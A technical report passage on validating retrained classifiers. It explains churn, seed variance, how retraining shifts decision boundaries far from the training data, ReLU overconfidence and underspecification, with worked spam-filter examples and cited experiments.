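# Validating retrained classifiers and detecting unintended changes in their behaviour

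## Classifiers, retraining and the meanings of validation

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or network traffic into benign and malicious. In a machine learning classifier, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples labelled with the right answer, so no programmer has to write it. The inputs change over time, so organisations retrain their classifiers, sometimes every night, and replace the old version with the new one. The new version may be more accurate on average and still give different answers on inputs that nobody meant to affect, including some unlike anything in the training data. Validating a retrained classifier means collecting evidence that it is fit to replace the old one, and much of the difficulty is in finding unintended changes before users do.

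### A spam filter and one update

Suppose the administrator of a company's mail server retrains its spam filter after a month of new mail. The version in use is the incumbent, and the retrained version, which the administrator has not yet approved, is the candidate.

Goodman and Yih (2006) built a spam filter on a simple statistical model, logistic regression, and current products still use it. One is the mail server software Stalwart. According to Stalwart's *Overview*, a page of the product's manual, its classifier breaks each message into features, such as the words of the subject and body and the domains of the sender and of any links. Each feature has a weight, a number that training has set. The classifier adds up the weights of the features present in a message and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the message is spam. That number is the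 score. In symbols:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here each $x_j$ is 1 if the message has feature $j$ and 0 if it does not, $w_j$ is the weight of that feature, and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example, the weights are 1.6 for a link to an unfamiliar domain, 0.9 for the word "invoice" and −1.2 for a known sender, and $b$ is −0.5. A message with all three features has $z = 0.8$ and a score of 0.69.

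A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter treats this message as spam. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to the other. Simpler filters have one cut-off, but Stalwart has several. A score between 0.40 and 0.60 adds nothing to the message's running total, a score from 0.60 up to 0.75 adds 2 points, and a score of 0.85 or more adds 8. Fixed rules, which recognise patterns known in advance, also add points.

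Training needs a way to measure how wrong a score is on one example. That measure is the loss. Logistic regression normally uses log loss, which is $-\ln s$ for a message that is spam and $-\ln(1-s)$ for one that is legitimate. If the invoice message really is spam, its loss at a score of 0.69 is 0.37. At a score of 0.01 the loss would be 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The labelled messages that the procedure works through are the training data, and training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all $n$ of them as small as possible:

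$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(s(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for message $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice an optimiser adjusts the weights a little after each example, and most versions, Stalwart's included, also shrink large weights and push those of rarely useful features towards zero.

Because this formula counts only the average, the weights that minimise it may score one kind of mail worse than before if they score enough other mail better. Suppose that most messages containing "invoice" in the new month were legitimate, and the weight of that word falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The score of the example message drops from 0.69 to 0.55, and the filter now delivers it. The administrator wanted to catch a new spam campaign and did not intend this change. Unrelated words can also affect each other. Stalwart stores its features in a fixed number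 of weights, so two features occasionally share one, and training on new mail containing one feature then changes the score of mail containing the other. Its developers regard this as a small amount of noise.

To find out whether the candidate is more accurate, the administrator needs test data, meaning labelled messages that were not used in training. The system in *Look Before You Launch* (2026), which predicts how fast different hardware will run a computing job, uses a common arrangement. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 in total, and holds out the most recent day for evaluation.

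### What an update can change

New data is only one of the things that can differ between incumbent and candidate.

| What changes | Example in a spam filter | New training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The newest month of mail comes in and the oldest drops out | Yes |
| Labels | The company decides that unwanted newsletters count as spam | Yes |
| Features | The filter starts to use the domains of links | Yes |
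| Architecture | A neural network replaces the logistic regression | Yes |
| Random seed | Training starts from different random numbers | Yes |
| Threshold | The cut-off moves from 0.6 to 0.7 | No |
| Compression | The server stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory | Not always |

A team that intends to make one of these changes can easily make two. Stalwart's *Training* describes a server that, by default, updates its existing model every 12 hours with the samples that have arrived since the last run. Switching to a different type or size of model discards everything the old one had learned, and the new one must be trained on the stored samples, which the server keeps for 180 days. On a server that has run for years, changing the architecture therefore also changes the training data, because the old model had learned from samples the server no longer has.

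### Why teams retrain

A classifier can become much less accurate if it is never updated. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changed partway through a stream of data. Without retraining, accuracy after the change fell to 0.51 on synthetic data, 0.29 on network-intrusion records and 0.49 on loan records. Retraining on a fixed schedule raised those figures to 0.66, 0.84 and 0.70.

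The schedule also beat two more complex policies when the change was abrupt or gradual. A policy that retrained whenever errors rose above a limit used most of its budget responding to random fluctuations before the real change occurred. Another, which retrained when a statistical drift detector was triggered, mostly missed slow changes. When the classifier instead adjusted its weights after every example, the choice of policy made no practical difference. These results are for a linear classifier that was given the right answer immediately after each prediction. A lender may wait years to find out whether a loan defaults, and Dasari expects such delays to hurt the policies that react to errors.

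Retraining can also achieve very little. In *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025), weekly or monthly retraining of price forecasting models for the German electricity reserve market changed revenue only marginally, and some models did worse. Those models are not classifiers, but *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) similarly argues that most scheduled retraining of network traffic classifiers is unnecessary because the data has not changed.

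So the decision comes down to costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings, $c$ the cost of each, $N$ the number of predictions per period, $e$ the cost of one error, and $\text{error}_t$ the expected error rate in period $t$ of whichever model is then in use. Suppose a retraining costs $2,000, a misfiled message costs 10 cents, and the server handles 100,000 messages a month. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by, say, more than four percentage points for five months. Drift alarms do poorly by this standard when retraining is expensive. They respond to a change in the data whatever the price of acting on it, and in the experiments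 of Regol and colleagues they called for retraining far too often.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, expresses the same trade-off as a rule that a team should retrain when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of a needless retraining divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. If a needless retraining costs $1,000 and a stale model would lose $500 a day for ten days, the team should retrain once it thinks the probability of a change is above 20%.

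Katz counts "potential regressions" in the cost of retraining, and Regol and colleagues also note that a new model brings more risk. Neither formula provides an estimate of that risk, so a team has to judge for itself how much harm a candidate might do on inputs where the incumbent worked, and it may have little idea. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) argues that few enterprises allow automatic retraining because it can worsen results on an important class of documents while average accuracy improves, and nobody notices until a critical document is mishandled. Many classifiers in production therefore stay frozen and slowly get worse, according to the paper.

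### Where the randomness lies

A trained classifier usually gives the same output every time it receives the same input, because its weights are fixed numbers and the score is calculated from them by arithmetic. People often describe machine learning systems as unpredictable, which conflates the trained model with the process that produced it. In Stalwart, new samples do not change the model until the next training run, and every machine in a cluster loads the same copy. However, some models draw random numbers when they make a prediction, and some hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which can alter the last digits of a score.

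The result of training can vary because many training procedures make random choices, whose sequence is fixed by a number called the random seed. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, point out that the seed hardly matters for logistic regression once the training data are fixed. For transformers, the neural networks behind most current language software, the seed affects the starting weights, the order of the examples and the units that training temporarily switches off. Yuan and Zobel trained each of their models 100 times on each task, with a new seed each time. In 9 of 11 cases, the transformers' F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation above 0.075. Researchers in information retrieval have taken differences of less than 0.02 as evidence of a better method. Yuan and Zobel did not tune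 the models to each task, which may have widened the spread.

Individual answers can also change between training runs while average accuracy stays nearly the same. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained one transformer, RoBERTa-large, five times on the same data, changing only the seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point between runs. Yet any two runs gave the same answer to just 94.8% of the questions on average. Each run got roughly 2.6% of the questions right that the other got wrong, so the differences cancelled out in the accuracy figures. Churn, the share of inputs on which two versions decide differently, can therefore arise even when the training data stays the same.

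Fixing the seed is of limited help. Yuan and Zobel review earlier work that reproduced identical results by fixing the seed and every other random component, but only on the same machine. Retraining on new data changes the course of training even when the seed is fixed.

### Two meanings of validation

In machine learning, "validation" usually means tuning. Developers hold back part of their data, try various settings, and keep the version that does best on the held-back part. At each time step in one experiment, Regol and colleagues chose the model with the best "validation accuracy" from a list of 188 pretrained image models. The chosen model's score on the held-back data tends to overstate how well it will do on new data, because the same data was used to choose it.

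Engineers and regulators mean something else. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US agency that regulates medical devices, takes its definition from the federal quality rules for device makers. Validation there is objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their submissions, and it reserves "test data" for data that played no part in development. (Under a rule with an effective date of February 2026, most of those quality requirements give way to an international standard, ISO 13485, which the agency considers substantially similar.)

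In this report, "validation" has its engineering sense of checking that a system is fit for use, and "tuning data" means the data that developers use to choose settings. High average accuracy is not enough to show that a classifier is fit for use. A spam filter with 99% accuracy on its test data may still quarantine every message from the company's largest supplier. Whether that makes the filter unfit depends on what the company needs its mail for, which the accuracy figure does not measure.

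### Behaviour shift, drift, overfitting and attack

A behaviour shift is a difference between the incumbent's and the candidate's outputs on the same inputs. It is unintended if the update was not meant to cause it. In late April 2025, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, began marking legitimate messages from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft blamed a machine learning model and fixed the problem by reverting to the previous version, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). The fix suggests that the two versions treated the same Gmail messages differently, although Microsoft's explanation did not specify what had changed between them. Days earlier, the service had also marked legitimate emails containing Adobe links as spam. Microsoft said those emails resembled spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

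Drift happens when the inputs to an unchanged model, or the right answers for those inputs, change over time. For example, if spammers reword their messages in March, a filter trained in February starts to miss them. Drift does not always do harm. Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted by the second half of the data, but the accuracy of a fraud classifier did not consistently fall. A team detects drift by comparing one model's inputs and errors this month with last month's. It can detect a behaviour shift before release by running two models on the same inputs.

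Overfitting is a gap between a single model's performance on its training data and on fresh data from the same source, so it can occur in a model that has no predecessor. If the only messages about Lisbon in a small training set came from one spam campaign, the filter may give "Lisbon" a large weight and then block a colleague's email about travel plans there. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* warns that frequent retraining on barely changed data can fit a model to unstable features for an insignificant gain.

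An attack requires someone who wants the classifier to fail. On a Stalwart server, when one user marks a message as junk, this also influences the filter for everyone else, though to a lesser degree. A user with a grudge could repeatedly mark a competitor's newsletters as junk until later versions of the filter began to block them for other people. This would also be a behaviour shift, and running the old and new versions on the same mail could reveal it, but the administrator could not tell from the comparison whether the cause was malice or an honest dislike of newsletters.

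## How retraining moves a decision boundary

When retraining changes the weight of a feature, such as the word "invoice", it changes the score of every message with that feature. Some of those messages are distant inputs, which differ so much from the training data that the data provide little or no evidence about how to classify them.

### A small tilt and a distant message

Suppose a spam filter looks at two numbers. The size of a message's attachments is $x_1$, and $x_2$ measures how suspicious the wording is. Both are on a scale where every message in the training data lies between −1 and 1. The incumbent and the candidate calculate these scores:

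$$s_{\text{old}} = \sigma(4x_2), \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(4(x_2 + 0.1x_1)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts $z$ into a score. With a threshold of 0.5, the incumbent's decision boundary is the line $x_2 = 0$ and the candidate's is $x_2 = -0.1x_1$. Within the training data, the two lines are never more than 0.1 apart, and no score changes by more than 0.1. If the messages were spread evenly over the square, churn would be 2.5%.

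A message at $(50, -2)$ has enormous attachments and very innocent wording. The incumbent gives it $z = -8$ and a score of about 0.0003. The candidate gives it $z = 4(-2+5) = 12$ and a score above 0.9999, so retraining has changed the classification from almost certainly legitimate to almost certainly spam. The candidate's $z$ exceeds the incumbent's by $0.4x_1$, which grows without limit as $x_1$ increases. At $x_1 = 50$ the candidate classifies everything with $x_2$ above −5 as spam, so wording in the normal range no longer affects the classification.

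Testing on messages from the same month would not reveal this, because they lie in the same square as the training data. The data also do not show that the incumbent was right about the distant message. The incumbent gave $x_1$ a weight of zero and the candidate gives it 0.4, but attachment size varies so little in the data that either weight fits almost equally well. If the incumbent's scores were exactly the right probabilities, switching to the candidate would raise the average log loss from 0.384 to about 0.387. In that case, a weight fitted to 150 training messages would still be at least 0.4 away from zero about a third of the time, by chance alone.

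### Why a local correction travels

The general reason lies in how training adjusts the weights. The number $z$ is the log-odds of the message being spam. The gradient of $z$ at an input, written $\nabla_w z(x)$, lists how fast the log-odds there would change as each weight changes. With log loss, the optimiser's small adjustment after example $x_i$ is

$$w^{+} = w - \eta\,\big(s(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla_w z(x_i)$$

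Here $\eta$ is the step size and $s(x_i) - y_i$ is the error in the score. The new weights apply to every other input as well. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, work out the effect on any input $x$ by multiplying the change in each weight by the sensitivity of $z(x)$ to that weight, and adding up:

$$z^{+}(x) - z(x) \approx -\eta\,\big(s(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\big\langle \nabla_w z(x),\, \nabla_w z(x_i)\big\rangle$$

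The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. If no weight affects the model's output on both inputs, the inner product is zero and the step does not change the output for $x$. A hand-written rule likewise has no effect on messages it does not match, but in a trained model the inner product is rarely zero.

For logistic regression, the gradient is $(1, x_1, x_2)$ and the formula is exact. Suppose the incumbent trains on a new spam message at $(1, 0)$, which it scores at 0.5, with a step size of 0.1. The inner product of that message's gradient with itself is 2, so its log-odds rise by 0.1 and its score rises to 0.525. The inner product with the gradient at $(50, -2)$ is 51, so the log-odds there rise by 2.55, about 25 times as much. About nine such steps, alternating between spam at $(1, 0)$ and legitimate mail at $(-1, 0)$,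 bring the incumbent very close to the candidate.

In a neural network, the formula is only an approximation. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows that its error in one step is of order $\eta^2$, which is negligible for small steps, though the neglected terms can matter over a long training run. Ren also tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a large step to make the effects visible. After one step on an image of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" for an image of a 9, and its output for a 0 hardly changed. The ranking of how strongly the digits affect one another stayed fairly stable for most of training, so these small effects could accumulate, although the pattern faded as the network approached its final state.

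The inner product of gradients is called the neural tangent kernel, and it depends on the network's current weights. Theorists often hold it fixed to make the mathematics tractable. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that with a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training has any influence, which leaves out most of what makes deep learning work. Which inputs a network treats as related during retraining therefore depends on the features it has learned, and nobody can work this out from the architecture in advance.

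### How far corrections reach in different classifiers

Some classifiers have no gradient at all, and others confine a correction to a small region, at least among ordinary inputs.

| Classifier | Inputs that one new example affects | What settles the answer far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Nearly all, and more strongly at large feature values | The weights |
| Nearest neighbour | Those closer to it than to any other example | Examples at the edge of the data |
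| Narrow radial kernels | Mostly those within a short distance | The constant term |
| Decision tree | Few, or whole branches if a high split moves | The outermost leaves |
| ReLU network | Mostly those that activate the same units | The network's outermost linear piece |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. A new example therefore changes answers only in its own cell, the set of inputs that are closer to it than to any other example. That cell is tiny where the data is dense, but at the edge of the data it can extend outwards forever. If a spam message at $(1, -0.3)$ is added to a spam filter's training data and no other example has $x_1$ above 0.97, it becomes the nearest neighbour of a message at $(50, -2)$, which the filter will then label as spam.

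A radial kernel classifier adds up bumps, each centred on a training example and shrinking with distance $r$ as $e^{-\gamma r^2}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a bump falls to about 0.01% of its height at a distance of 3. With $\gamma = 0.001$, it still has 9% of its height at a distance of 49, so these classifiers are local only if the bumps are narrow. Many of them add a constant to the sum, which is all that remains far from the data. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) studies this in the support vector machine, a two-class classifier that often uses such bumps and decides by the sign of the total. The region assigned to the positive class is finite only if the constant meets a condition, which the paper enforces by making the constant negative. At least one class's region always extends without limit. Retraining that moves the constant from −0.01 to 0.01 would therefore barely affect decisions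 near the data but would reverse every decision sufficiently far away.

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests, such as whether $x_2$ is above 0. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf with a final class. According to an EPFL course page, changing a few training points can change the first split and with it the rest of the tree. Suppose the retrained tree first tests whether $x_1$ is above 0.9 and labels every message that passes as spam. If the training data are evenly spread, only about 5% of them fall in that leaf, but it also covers every message with attachments larger than those in the training square, including the one at $(50, -2)$.

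*Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, notes that a small change in the sample can produce a drastically different decision tree, but that with enough training data the different trees perform equally well. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that many trees have similar predictive power, so a slight change in the data can make a different one the best. They worry about a doctor who has learned to trust one tree and then receives a very different one after retraining. Their method looks for stable trees, and across six healthcare datasets it improved stability by 38% on average but reduced predictive power by 4.6%. However, their stability measure compares the structure of the trees, and two trees with different structures can still give mostly the same answers.

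Neural networks are harder to classify. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. He and Su compared the effect of a training step on another input with its effect on the training example itself. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{\text{change at } x}{\text{change at } x_i} \approx \frac{x \cdot x_i + 1}{\|x_i\|^2 + 1} \times \frac{\text{units active at both } x \text{ and } x_i}{\text{units active at } x_i}$$

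The second fraction, which is absent for a linear classifier, gives a network some protection because dissimilar inputs tend to activate different units. He and Su measured this on two synthetic datasets. In ReLU networks, the effect of a step fell steadily with distance from the training example, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14. They compare the ReLU networks' behaviour to that of nearest-neighbour rules.

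But those measurements compared points within the data, and the first fraction still grows as $x$ moves away. In the spam example it is 25.5 for the message at $(50, -2)$. Even if only a tenth of the units were active at both inputs, the network's output would change about 2.5 times as much for the distant message as for the training example. So a network that makes local corrections among familiar inputs can still change a lot on distant ones. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a related contrast within single networks. Along closed paths through the space of possible images, a trained network's output changed much less near training images than elsewhere. They varied the input and kept the network fixed, so this is only indirect evidence about retraining.

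### Near-certainty far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks usually give unfamiliar inputs high-confidence scores if the inputs are extreme enough. Validators therefore can't rely on scores near the middle to reveal a shift between versions or trigger a human check.

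A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region it is affine, meaning that the output for each class $k$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The theorem assumes that in no region do two classes have identical weights $v_k$. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability approaches 1 as one multiplies $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$:

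$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never returns to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, the output for each class is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, which changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

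Logistic regression is the simplest case, with two classes and a single region. On the line through $(50, -2)$, the margin in favour of spam falls by 8 for each unit of $\alpha$ in the incumbent and rises by 12 in the candidate. As $\alpha$ grows, the incumbent's confidence in "not spam" and the candidate's confidence in "spam" both increase. The same could happen in a network whenever retraining changes which class has the highest rate in an outer region. The theorem covers only one network at a time, so finding out how often this happens requires experiments on retrained models.

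The condition about identical weights is mild. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. The more important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. This is true of an attachment size or a sum of money, but a pixel has a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly cover images. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, this limit made less difference than one might expect. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When they forced the enlarged values back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

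The theorem does not apply to other kinds of network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that people often overstate such results, which are about ReLU networks. If a network's units level off at large inputs, its output approaches a constant as the input moves farther away in a fixed direction. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, keeps the outputs bounded. Batch normalisation, which fits its scale to the training data, does not guarantee this.

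ReLU networks also seem to become less confident on many of the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as noise, rotation, and sketches in place of photographs. The further an input was from the training data, the closer the output came to a constant. For classifiers, that constant was roughly the proportion of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weak signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms mostly determined the output. The pattern did not hold in every case, and it failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

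The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues made inputs larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly used unusual inputs that were not extremely large. Kang and colleagues' finding is more reassuring for retraining, since two versions that predict the same constant on unusual inputs will agree. But if the share of spam in the training data rose from 40% to 60%, the constant would rise with it, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reverse its decision on every message where it had used that constant.

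### Remedies and their limits

Temperature scaling, the simplest attempt to fix this overconfidence, divides all the outputs by a number greater than 1 before applying softmax. This makes scores more moderate, but the leading class's margin still grows without limit, so the classifier still becomes nearly certain at a slightly greater distance. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the classifier's confidence on these distant inputs is high.

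Averaging several networks may not reveal that inputs are getting stranger, even though the networks might disagree about such inputs. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves, under some assumptions, that the usual measures of uncertainty from a group of ReLU networks also settle at fixed values far from the data.

Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the variant that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on such worst-case noise fell from 100% to 11%, and the error rate on ordinary test images fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.4%. But confidence on photographs from a related dataset with different classes was still 76%. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor also still made the network nearly certain, though the median factor needed on CIFAR-10 rose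 from 8.1 to 45.3.

Rashid and colleagues gave the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The outputs for ordinary classes grow in proportion to the network's internal features $G(x)$, while the output for the extra class grows with their squares:

$$f_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad \text{all entries of } w_{K+1} \text{ positive}$$

In a ReLU network the extra class therefore wins in the end, in almost every direction. To make it work at shorter distances too, the authors trained it on 300,000 random images. They then set each method to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

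| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Other image datasets and ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% |
| Training for low confidence on unrelated images | 100% | 12% |
| Extra class without the squares | 20% | 6% |
| Statistical model of the network's features | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with the squares | 0% | 6% |

The statistical model, which estimates how common an input's features are, succeeded on inputs very far from the data but did poorly on nearby ones, so these are evidently separate problems. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to changes, relies on a similar estimate. Its proof that the estimate goes to zero far from the data assumes that the features do not duplicate one another in a certain sense. The squared class did well on both tests, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, it still accepted 26%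 of the nearby inputs. Its guarantee also applies only in the limit, and the theorem gives no distance at which the extra class takes over.

Radial kernels do come with such a distance. For a network that consists only of bumps, without a constant term, Hein and colleagues show that all $K$ probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

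$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}$$

where $A$ measures how much the heights of the bumps differ between classes. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.5 is enough. Two versions with those values would both give scores between 0.49 and 0.51 beyond that distance, so neither could be confidently wrong there. Hein and colleagues regard a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

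### When scores shift but the ranking does not

A candidate can also change decisions on ordinary inputs while ranking them exactly as the incumbent did. Suppose retraining multiplies every log-odds by 0.8. This is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.25, which a team might apply deliberately to make scores less extreme. Stronger weight decay, the training penalty that shrinks large weights, is known to reduce overconfidence and can produce something similar as a side effect.

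Suppose also that the filter quarantines messages that score at least 0.9, and that this threshold stays the same. A score of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. To reach that after the shrinkage, a message must have started with log-odds of at least $2.20/0.8 = 2.75$, which corresponds to an old score of 0.94.

| Old score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New score | Quarantined before | Quarantined now |
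|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.59 | 0.83 | No | No |
| 0.92 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| 0.96 | 3.18 | 2.54 | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |

Messages that used to score between 0.90 and 0.94 now reach the inbox. Measures that depend only on the ranking are unchanged, and so is accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A team that looked only at those figures would miss the change. Lowering the threshold to 0.853 would restore every old decision.

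In the two-feature example, this shrinkage moves the incumbent's boundary for a score of 0.9 from $x_2 = 0.55$ to $x_2 = 0.69$. The shift is the same at every attachment size, whereas the shift from the tilt grew with distance. The band between the old and new boundaries also runs through the training data. If messages were spread evenly over the square, about 7% of them would no longer be quarantined, nearly three times the churn that the tilt caused there.

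## Evidence that retraining changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments on real systems show how much retraining changes answers on unfamiliar inputs. Many of them train one model repeatedly on the same data, with a new random seed each time. A real update usually changes the data too, which can also alter the model's behaviour.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Let $R_P(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on the distribution $P$ that the training data came from, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the architecture can express. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the near-best models are

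$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon \Big\}$$

Ordinary testing cannot distinguish between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, which matters only when they treat inputs from another distribution differently. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures underspecification by the size of the largest set of models that all fit the training and tuning data but almost always give different answers to shifted inputs. This definition is too strict for two classes if taken literally, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input.

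Suppose that in a spam filter's training data, the word "refund" and a link to a certain domain appear only together. The data then determine the sum of their two weights but not how it is divided between them. One filter might give the link a weight of 2 and the word 0, and another might do the opposite. If the constant $b$ is −1 and no other feature matters, both filters score training messages with the pair at 0.73 and all others at 0.27. When a customer writes "refund" without the link, the first filter gives a score of 0.27 and the second gives 0.73.

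To find out which filter is right, the administrator needs messages that contain the word or the link but not both. A million more messages of the same kind as before would not help, which is how underspecification differs from having too little data. In the earlier example of the tilted boundary, by contrast, attachment size varied a little within the training data, so a hundred times as many messages would have cut the typical error in its weight about tenfold.

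Unlike underspecification, ordinary error lowers accuracy on the test data. D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong rule. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so any model that made the best use of those images would depend on it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. An underspecified pipeline can be recognised because its retrained versions fail in different ways.

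A logistic regression filter with weight decay would give the word and the link a weight of roughly 1 each every time it was trained, because the seed has little effect on this type of model. A neural network can have many equally good solutions, and the seed may determine which one training reaches.

### Fifty versions of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took a larger network called BiT, already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on new data) 30 times. All 30 runs began from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed and in how the final layer's starting weights were chosen.

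They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. One set contained ImageNet photographs artificially damaged at the highest intensity. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
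| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread between ResNets was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. It was much smaller for changes in brightness, so the seed matters far more for some kinds of unfamiliar input than for others. Tests on ordinary images alone would have made all 50 networks look interchangeable.

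The medical models were designed for use in clinics. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times, changing only the random starting weights, and tested it on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between runs on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the new camera's smaller sample (287 pictures against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between scores and actual rates of disease) on all four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one.

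The evidence from D'Amour and colleagues' skin condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more between ten versions of the classifier within some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain this for most types. The exception was type IV on a standard six-point scale of skin colour (p = 0.03), and they treat that result as exploratory.

### One language classifier fine-tuned a hundred times

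An earlier experiment produced a much wider spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained BERT and the same examples, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

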